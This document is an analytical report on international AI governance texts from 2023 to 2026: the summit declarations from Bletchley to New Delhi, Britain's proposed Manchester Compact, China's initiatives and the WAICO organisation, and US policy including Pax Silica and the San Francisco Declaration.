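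India also attached more follow-up projects to its declaration than any earlier host. The text mentions a charter on spreading access to AI, two "commons" for sharing tools and successful applications, a network of scientific institutions, a platform for social projects and several sets of guidance. But the governments did not promise to join or fund any of them. In the copy published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, governments mostly "take note of" the projects, which in diplomacy means acknowledging something without approving it. India could therefore present a long list of results, and a government that disliked one of them had little reason to reject the declaration.

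CEPA argues that the broad support was "by design", because the declaration sets no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* is more favourable, crediting the summit with giving developing countries a louder voice and linking digital infrastructure to their needs. The two assessments are compatible, because India got almost everyone to agree that access to AI matters but left open who would pay for it.

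### How the wording changed

The word counts in the table show how far the hosts moved the agenda. They cover each text's body and section headings, but not its title, and include related forms such as "risk-based" and "accessible".

| Declaration | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Frontier" | "Access" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
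| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Bletchley is the longest of the four declarations, but by far too little to explain the difference. The only risk the Paris declaration mentions is to "information integrity", the reliability of what people read and see.

A sentence from the 2023 Bletchley declaration seems to reappear in a much weaker form in the 2026 New Delhi declaration. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A drafter may have started from the old sentence and replaced the parts that some government disliked, but nobody has published the drafts to confirm this. AI models had become far more capable between the two summits, so the reason for urgency remained.

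Governments also came to expect less of AI companies. At Bletchley, they said that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and mentioned testing and evaluation as ways to meet it. In Seoul, leaders recognised a "particular responsibility" and pointed to the companies' new commitments. In Paris, governments only noted those commitments, and in New Delhi they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

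Development was already mentioned at Bletchley, became more prominent over later summits, and was the main subject by New Delhi. The Bletchley signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building", but in a subordinate part of a long sentence. At Seoul, leaders wanted to "bridge AI and digital divides between and within countries". The Paris signatories stressed the "urgency" of narrowing inequalities, whereas the Bletchley signatories had used that word about frontier risk.

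The meaning of inclusion also changed. The Bletchley declaration often used "inclusive" to describe the talks, as in "an inclusive global dialogue". The New Delhi text does not use the word, and refers instead to computing power, skills and other resources that people might receive. If those resources arrive, this is arguably a better kind of inclusion for a poor country.

The host's choice of theme probably contributed at least as much to the fading of safety as the growing guest lists did. A text for some 90 countries must satisfy more people than a text for 28, but mentions of risk fell from 18 to 4 at Seoul, even though it had by far the fewest endorsers, all of them fairly close partners. Governments' own priorities were changing as well, and a host that had insisted on frontier risk in 2026 might have ended up with a much shorter list of endorsers.

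### Proposals to share the host's power

In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed a remedy in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The co-authors came from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, and several were in China. They thought flexibility had helped the first two summits succeed, but worried that the subject would drift if every host could choose a new one.

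The memo's main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI and would consist of a core group chosen by criteria such as AI capability, expertise and authority over leading developers. The memo suggests 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU, with the big AI companies as possible observers. The second track would cover the public benefits of AI and be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda. Any political declaration would concentrate on the first track.

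The memo recommended a small secretariat that would keep the work going between summits and stay in place as hosts changed. Three successive hosts would plan together under a multi-year roadmap, and officials would hold technical meetings between summits. Countries in the core group would bid to host. Each host would be chosen two years ahead, and the role would rotate between regions where possible.

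One objection to a club of AI powers is that it would decide the most important questions and leave the rest of the world to discuss the benefits. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a selective group would lose some legitimacy, but think countries would struggle to agree on anything demanding at a meeting open to everyone. The New Delhi declaration gives their view some support. But many of its endorsers had never been included in an AI summit declaration before, and a selective group might lose that wider participation.

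A host also has little reason to give up its freedom. Velasco and colleagues recognise that leaders devote time and prestige to a summit because they can shape it around their national priorities, and that too many rules could weaken their commitment. They would leave the host final authority over what its summit produces. That makes the plan easier to accept, but a determined host could still ignore the roadmap.

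So far hosts have kept most of their power. In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series still relied on "informal governance structures, host-driven agendas, and an ad hoc secretariat". They again argued for two tracks and a more durable secretariat, and said that reaching a larger public should not take away from work on frontier AI.

Governments now announce hosts further in advance. According to CEPA, Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. Switzerland was not on the memo's suggested list of core members, so it might not have been eligible under the original plan. But the memo also recommended neutral venues because rival powers can attend them more easily, and Switzerland has one of the strongest claims to neutrality.

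### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain will get another chance to set the agenda in 2027, when it takes over the G20 presidency. The group's summit will take place in Manchester that November. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

The plan brings back the subject that had disappeared by New Delhi. Burnham is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes as a core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants agreement on four guardrails:

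- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are more specific than most of the New Delhi text, and outsiders could check some of them. For example, if a developer took months to report a serious incident, other governments might well find out.

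Burnham is using most of the tools available to a summit host. He has named the text after the host city and put AI at the top of the agenda. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami under the American presidency, so Britain's proposals will be circulating before its own presidency begins. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could make the institute the natural centre of any follow-up.

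A G20 presidency can invite extra guests but cannot leave out a member, and any member can block the text. In early September 2026 the group adopted an American-led text, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), which begins with AI's promise for industry and productivity. All the members also backed Washington's preference for using existing regulators over creating new ones, according to *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (TechRepublic, 2026). Burnham's guardrails do not strictly require a new regulator, so the two compacts could coexist in principle. But *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump rejects the global rules Burnham is seeking.

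*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) described in September how Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. That same week, he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. China may reasonably question Britain's neutrality, although the partnership might also make Washington more willing to listen to Britain.

Britain would be more credible if it adopted at home what it asks of others. Its latest budget includes £500 million for a package that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for public services, so the government is paying for at least part of what it recommends. But it has no timetable for an AI bill, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments can use the same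 argument, and if they all wait for an agreement before passing laws, AI regulation will depend mostly on that agreement.

The schedule is another difficulty, since Burnham acknowledged that AI might advance so quickly that governments would need safeguards before November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suspects that the timetable could change dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. If a member blocks the compact, Britain could still publish it for willing governments to sign, as France did in Paris. The text would be stronger, but possibly without the support of the United States or China, whose companies build nearly all the systems it is meant to control.

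## What does China seek from its declarations on AI?

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, but other governments wrote the first drafts. Since October 2023 it has also issued its own texts, and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Chinese officials present these efforts as a service to developing countries. Outside observers have also seen attempts to gain influence and sell Chinese technology, along with some real concern about safety.

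### From an appeal to an organisation

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The United States had tightened its rules on chip exports the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. In the English text, China asks other countries to give equal weight to development and security, test AI systems according to their level of risk, share knowledge and make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). It also supports discussing a new international institution for AI within the UN framework. China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent the Initiative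 to the Secretary-General five days after the announcement (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

*How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023), a briefing from the Tokyo think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, describes how Chinese media covered China's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration that November. Chinese outlets quoted experts who said that a future model for handling AI risks was taking shape with China's participation, and that the country was too big to ignore.

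The Shanghai Declaration followed in July 2024, at the city's annual World AI Conference. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) that it was meant to extend the Initiative and put its principles into practice. The Declaration adds passages on jobs, public consultation and the fair distribution of AI infrastructure. Many of its sentences begin "We agree", but the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists no governments that agreed, so nobody can hold a particular state to it.

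The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), released at the next conference on 26 July, is more practical. Its 13 points include joint laboratories, shared datasets, standards for AI's energy and water efficiency, and arrangements for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. China also backed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO.

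A year later China produced several texts in two days. Governments signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July 2026. On 17 July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an action plan with other departments. The plan covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xi opened the 2026 conference the same day, and China, as chair, issued a 15-point statement, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting* (2026). Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but a chair's statement generally commits only the chair. Hosts often issue one when they lack, or do not want to negotiate, a text that every delegation accepts.

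The table compares the English wording of the four texts that China addressed to other countries. It leaves out the planning agency's document and the WAICO agreement.

| Idea | Initiative, 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Chair's Statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Yes | Not by name; respect for other countries' laws and systems | Yes | Yes, as a principle of WAICO |
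| Equal rights for all countries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opposition to exclusive groups of states | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI as an international public good | No | No | Yes | No |
| Role of the UN | Framework for a new institution | "Main channel" | "Main channel" | "Central role" |
| Human control of AI | Yes | "Human decision-making and supervision" | Only "controllability" | Yes |
| "Human rights" | No | No | No | No |

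### What the recurring terms do

In the Initiative, respect for sovereignty means that anyone who supplies AI abroad should obey local law, and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs. Governments that worry about foreign chatbots influencing their elections can support this, as can governments that censor chatbots. The principle also lets China argue that foreign criticism of its censorship is interference. Sovereignty may also explain why the phrase "human rights" is missing from all four texts, although China has accepted the phrase elsewhere, including in the Bletchley Declaration.

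China says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" includes rule by a communist party. If every country has this right, a government that refuses to sell chips to China is discriminating against China, even if it cites security reasons.

China's opposition to exclusive groupings rests on the same argument. In 2023 it condemned "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with "unilateral coercive measures". It named no one, but the United States and its partners were the obvious target. The later texts are milder. The Action Plan includes a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", and the 2026 statement includes one for stable supply chains and fair competition between companies. Xi was a little more pointed. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*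 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) summarises a speech in which he opposed any attempt at "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. By then China was recruiting members for WAICO, and countries that buy American technology would find the milder language easier to accept.

The 2025 Action Plan describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be kept from using. Open-source models roughly fit this definition, because anyone can download a copy without using up the original. Chips do not, because a chip in one data centre is unavailable to another, and neither do models sold by subscription. Diplomats use the term more loosely, for something a state provides for the benefit of others. Xi used it this way in 2026 when he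 spoke of China "providing international public goods relating to AI". The Action Plan's wording implies that nobody should withhold AI from other countries, while Xi's gives China credit for supplying it.

China also has practical reasons to want the UN as the main channel for AI governance. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote and developing countries are a large majority, so proposals about access and capacity-building do well there. This is forum shopping, though many poorer countries prefer the UN for the same reason.

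### Discourse power

Chinese officials and scholars use the word *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power", to mean influence over the terms in which people discuss an issue. The last syllable can mean either "right" or "power", so the word covers both the right to speak and the power to make others listen. Chinese writers have long complained that Western countries have too much of it. Getting other countries to describe export controls as "technology barriers" makes the controls harder to defend, because few governments would argue in favour of barriers.

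Discourse power grows through repetition. In November 2023 Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, proposed that the new Initiative guide the development of technical standards and become a key part of international exchanges, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Gao also suggested organising research and discussion on the Initiative at major events and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions".

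Similar language has since appeared in other groups' texts. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes China, Russia and India, adopted a text on AI that refers to national sovereignty and a balance between development and security (reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). In July 2026 officials from the Asia-Pacific group APEC, which includes the United States, met in Chengdu under the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All" (APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026)). China used almost the same slogan for WAICO. But China hosted the Chengdu meeting and probably chose its theme, and it is a leading member of the Shanghai group. Governments also supported sovereignty and the UN long before China's AI diplomacy began. It would be stronger evidence of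 China's influence if governments started to call AI an international public good in texts that China had no part in drafting.

Some critics see all this as soft power that promotes a state-led model of AI governance, and there is some evidence for their view. All four texts call in some form for AI systems or services to be traceable, meaning that someone can reconstruct what a system did and who used it. Traceability helps investigators after an accident, but it also helps a government that wants to watch its citizens. The Shanghai Declaration calls for a system of ethical review and for fighting the use of AI to "manipulate public opinion", a phrase that an authoritarian government can interpret broadly.

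China encourages countries to write AI laws that suit their own conditions, and the 2026 statement favours innovation that is "enterprise-led" and "market-driven". China seems to want other governments to accept its system more than it wants them to copy it. That would explain how a democracy such as Brazil could join WAICO without adopting anything like Chinese censorship.

### What WAICO is, and who has joined

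WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its purposes are to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep its development beneficial, safe and fair. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The chair's statement puts more emphasis on helping the Global South catch up. Any country may join.

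The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement leaves out important details, such as how members will vote, who will pay and how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. The voting rules matter most, because a group of small states could outvote China if each member has one vote, while China would probably dominate if votes depend on contributions.

WAICO is also in some tension with China's support for the UN. In 2023 China proposed discussing an institution within the UN framework, but it then founded one outside it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, and China promises that WAICO will stay in touch with other international organisations. But every government has a limited number of AI officials, and work in Shanghai leaves them less time for the UN's Global Dialogue.

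On 16 July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, reported that the founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos are among the Asian members. According to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

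That makes 37, but on 9 November foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Another country may have signed in the meantime, or the ministry may not have counted China among the original 29.

Sources also disagree about African participation in WAICO. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion on 23 July that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helped to organise. Some speakers, who were anonymous under the meeting's rules, said WAICO had "few African participants", although by Reuters' count African countries made up more than a third of the founders. The speakers may have been thinking of senior officials, since none of the five foreign signatories whom the Chinese foreign ministry named was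 African. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania have since brought the African total to at least 13, still less than a quarter of the continent's 54 states.

### Optics or commitment?

Speakers at the same meeting said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that no Western country had joined and that few senior figures had signed. The membership has grown since then, but China has not published any promise by another member to contribute money, chips or staff, which supports their point about commitments.

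However, a government that cared only about appearances could have stopped at the chair's statement. Founding an organisation by treaty costs more. In Quek's terms, the money China spends setting up a headquarters is a sunk cost, and the yearly running expenses are an instalment cost. Xi also called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development", so it would be embarrassing if the organisation did nothing.

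China has followed through on something like this before. On 30 May 2025 it signed a convention to create an organisation, based in Hong Kong, that mediates international disputes. Its legislature soon ratified the convention, according to the organisation itself (IOMed, 2025). China Diplomacy (2025) reported that representatives of more than 30 founding members attended an inauguration ceremony that October. But when China ratified the convention, it declared that it would not take its World Trade Organization disputes to the new body. A state can therefore found an international organisation without letting it handle the state's most important disputes.

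China has also ratified the WAICO agreement. Its legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, in the same sitting as laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). The legislature hardly ever defies the leadership, so this approval was much easier to secure than a vote in the US Senate. Three days later Guo said China would keep working to get the organisation running, which implies that it was not yet operating.

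Joining has required much less of the other members. Of the eight countries that signed in late July, five were represented by their ambassadors to China, and a sixth, Vietnam, by the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy there. Ratification and membership fees, if there are any, will be a better test of their interest, just as ratifying investment treaties mattered more to investors than signing them.

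### What developing countries get

Xi's July 2026 speech included three specific offers. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. It will develop AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI-based weather-warning system.

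Other governments will be able to check these promises, which is unusual for an AI declaration. The promises are also rather small. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's 37 other members if all the places went to them. A weather-warning system could save many lives in a country that floods often, but it would not help that country build its own AI.

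Chinese companies may have done more than Chinese diplomats to build up other countries' AI capacity. Participants in the Brookings dialogue suggested that China has contributed mainly by releasing open-source models, which a university or ministry can download and adapt to a local language without asking Beijing. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao et al., 2026), gives Malaysia as an example. A company there runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Malaysia's national AI platform uses adapted models from another Chinese firm, Z.ai.

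Yao et al. warn that developing countries may remain providers of data, consumers and followers of rules set by others. They argue that good cooperation should leave these countries with their own computing infrastructure, trained staff and tools for testing safety, not just purchased equipment, access to platforms and short courses. Xi's offer of training places is weak by that standard. Malaysia's case is better because it can keep a model it has downloaded, but it still depends on suppliers for new chips. Yao et al. describe this as sovereignty, though Malaysia may have partly exchanged dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones.

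In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, a commentary published by the state news agency Xinhua, Yao (2026) argues that China's projects have taken its efforts beyond a declaration of values, and that WAICO can make capacity-building permanent by giving governments a standing place to coordinate rules and projects. As a scholar at a Chinese state university, Yao has little freedom to say otherwise, but there is some demand for what the commentary describes. TICON Africa, an association of technology groups, welcomed WAICO as an opportunity for the continent, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. Speakers at the Brookings dialogue also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

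### Industrial policy turned outward

Many of China's proposals for the world resemble its policies at home. Its domestic "AI Plus" programme aims to expand the use of AI in factories, hospitals and public services. The same slogan appears in the Action Plan, in the chair's statement (as "AI+") and in a separate international cooperation initiative that China launched in 2025. Participants in the Brookings dialogue recognised an approach China had taken with earlier information technologies, which was to spread the technology quickly at home and present itself abroad as an open partner.

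Commercial interests appear throughout these texts. The Action Plan lists "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", where sellers meet buyers, among the ways to help developing countries. It also proposes a unified system of standards for computing power. In the chair's statement, China suggests new trade rules for AI and says countries should recognise each other's standards. If WAICO's members adopted standards that Chinese products already met, Chinese firms would find it easier to sell to them, and foreign competitors might have to redesign their products.

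The offer can still be sincere. A Kenyan hospital can benefit from a cheap Chinese model even if the developer released it to win customers. But an offer that depends on commercial interests may change when those interests do. Tanner and colleagues record that commercial pressure has already moved Chinese companies towards a more mixed approach to openness, with staged releases. China's diplomats can promise open-source AI, but they rely on companies that have to earn money. The chair's statement itself calls to "respect the independent choices of enterprises" about open source, which gives the companies room to keep their best models closed.

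### How much does China care about safety?

China wrote about AI risk before it founded WAICO, and its attention to risk has not declined as it did in the summit declarations. The Initiative includes risk-based testing and human control. Only one of the Action Plan's 13 main points, the tenth, is about safety, but the chair's statement of July 2026 has four points on the subject. They cover general security risks, frontier models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals.

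The 2026 wording is also more specific. China warns that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It wants leading companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails. It says agents need clear limits on their authority, and people need a way to trace what the agents have done. The new concern about infrastructure may be a reaction to models as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

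The statement's request for prudence from the leading developers is probably not just an attempt to slow American companies, although it would slow them more than their Chinese rivals because they lead in frontier models. If that were its only aim, China would have little reason to write safety into rules for its own companies. Yet it also asks for guardrails on large models and agents, which Chinese companies build too. According to participants in the Brookings dialogue, Chinese AI law includes the main risk categories from the international safety reports: misuse, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole.

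Participants disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought only evidence of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would do so. Others thought new frontier models and recent American actions had already begun to change minds in Beijing. The public texts do not settle the disagreement, because none of them gives a threshold at which a developer should stop training or withhold a model. WAICO's main functions, as RCC lists them, do not include testing frontier models either, though its members could add that work. China would be making a real concession if it let other members examine its companies' most capable models.

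## What does the United States seek from the texts it writes and those it refuses?

The United States has relied on declarations rather than founding an organisation like WAICO. Under President Joe Biden, American diplomats used them to try to get many governments to agree on what safe and trustworthy AI means. Since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, they have instead tried to gather partners around American technology and to stop international bodies from setting common rules.

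### Biden: norms for everyone, chips for some

In the State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024), Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, offered to work with any country committed to technology that is "open, safe, and secure". The strategy aimed to influence how people around the world design, govern and use digital technology, and to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

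The Biden administration wanted to spread norms, which gave it good reason to like large forums. It endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and it persuaded several dozen governments, including those of Kenya, Morocco and the Bahamas, to join it in backing a UN resolution on trustworthy AI (EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024)). It also offered poorer countries a scheme to expand access to AI and the skills to use it, which the State Department announced in *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024). The companies, named in State Department remarks from the launch, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so Biden's diplomats were promoting American products as well as American norms.

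The United States opened its norms to any government but restricted access to the best chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* divides American policy into a "protect" track of export controls and a "promote" track of coalitions and investment. Just before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule under the protect track that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI computing power. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore were in the second tier and objected to staying at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration later withdrew the rule, and all three countries have since joined its Pax Silica coalition.

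### Vance in Paris

The Paris summit began three weeks after Trump took office. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. He set out four aims: American AI should remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice, governments should not kill the industry by overregulating it, AI should be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate, but criticised the EU's digital rules and warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states.

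The United States then declined to endorse the summit's statement. It published no detailed explanation. The reason it gave, that the statement would slow innovation, is weak if taken literally, because the signatories set no rules for companies and only noted the safety pledges that developers had already made.

The Trump administration probably objected more to the text's general direction. The priorities HCAMag lists include making AI sustainable "for people and the planet" and promoting coordination in international governance. The new administration was hostile to climate policy and international regulation, and the statement also gave a Chinese conference a place in the follow-up. Timing may have mattered too. EU officials were already reviewing a draft on 14 January, when Biden was still president, so Trump's officials had only a few weeks to change a nearly finished text. Other governments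 also learned more about the new policy from the refusal than they would have from a signature on a vague statement.

### Why the same government signed in New Delhi

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration without softening its position on global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, said in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global AI governance, New India Abroad reported. He had said much the same to the UN Security Council in September 2025.

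The signature and the remark are compatible because India's text called for very little and did not mention governance. MeriTalk quotes a passage in which the signatories call their seven areas of work the foundation of "global AI cooperation". The Trump administration accepts cooperation in which governments share tools and open markets to each other's companies, but it objects to governance by an international body that tells those companies what to do.

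The United States also had a reason to please India, the summit's host. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, and signed the India-US AI Opportunity Partnership statement with the United States, according to Lokmat Times. A second refusal would have embarrassed India just as it was moving closer to the United States. Kratsios also used the summit to promote American AI, announcing a National Champions Initiative to fit partner countries' companies into the "American AI stack", the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. The Atlantic Council notes that the Commerce Department's guidance on AI exports, released the following month, did not mention this initiative.

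Either reason might have been enough. The declaration was so undemanding that Washington could probably have signed it whoever was hosting.

### The first Pax Silica declaration

Pax Silica starts from the fact that no country makes everything AI needs. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region controls over 65% of the world market. Some of these favour the United States and its allies. For example, the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips. Others favour China, which mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90%. China showed that it was prepared to exploit its position in 2023, when it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

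The State Department held the first Pax Silica summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The seven original signatories were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration*. The Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, which is probably why Elcano and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* count nine founders.

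The Lithuanian government's copy of the full *Pax Silica Declaration* contains the word "security" nine times and never mentions "safety". The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect investors from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". These are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry, though the signatories do not name China. They "encourage" joint work on everything from minerals to frontier models, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology, which is the main benefit of joining.

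The passage closest to export controls is also cautious. The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each government can keep its own rules rather than adopt the American ones.

The text exists in more than one version. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces a paragraph about Trump's call for America to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy", which the Lithuanian copy omits. A government that wanted secure supply chains but not to praise an American president would find the shorter version easier to sign.

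### From a slogan to a joint statement

The group grew quickly. It had 14 signatories by its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan then joined, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Vance had used the word "opportunity" in Paris to express the same idea. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said that "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). That month, the US government placed an embargo on Anthropic's latest models.

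MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as one in which nations "commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulations". That is stronger than the text. In the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories have three priorities:

- on regulation, they "support the adoption of" policies that advance innovation and investment, and "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment;
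- on cooperation, they "plan to deepen" joint work on energy, minerals, skills and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack";
- on private industry, they "endeavor to facilitate" venture capital and research partnerships across borders, and intend to help companies invest in data centres.

None of this obliges a government to repeal a law or refrain from passing one. A country with strict AI rules could sign and argue that its rules make AI "secure and trusted", which the signatories also want. The statement is still useful to Washington because, if a signatory later proposes a demanding law, American officials and companies can cite the statement it signed to argue against the law.

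Washington seems to have softened the June text to attract more countries. Much of its first priority comes from the statement India and the United States signed in February. In Helberg's summary of that statement, both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" pro-innovation rules so that developers can "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". The June text replaces the pledge with support and drops "rapidly". It also replaces "coders" and "creators" with workers, citizens and communities.

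The statement ends by naming "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" as values the signatories share. Of the three values in the State Department's 2024 strategy, it keeps the rule of law but drops human rights and democracy. This change makes it easier for a monarchy such as the UAE to work with Washington on AI, and harder for Washington to use these texts to criticise how a partner uses the technology.

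### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at what Helberg's office called a Founders Retreat, part of the group signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Reports differ on how many signed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, counted eight partners. The State Department's release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants". The department's list, in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), has the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives the same ten names.

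The signatories go further than in December. They agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and define two kinds of assets that they will work together to protect:

- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile government a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- Critical infrastructure includes the ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms on which AI supply chains depend.

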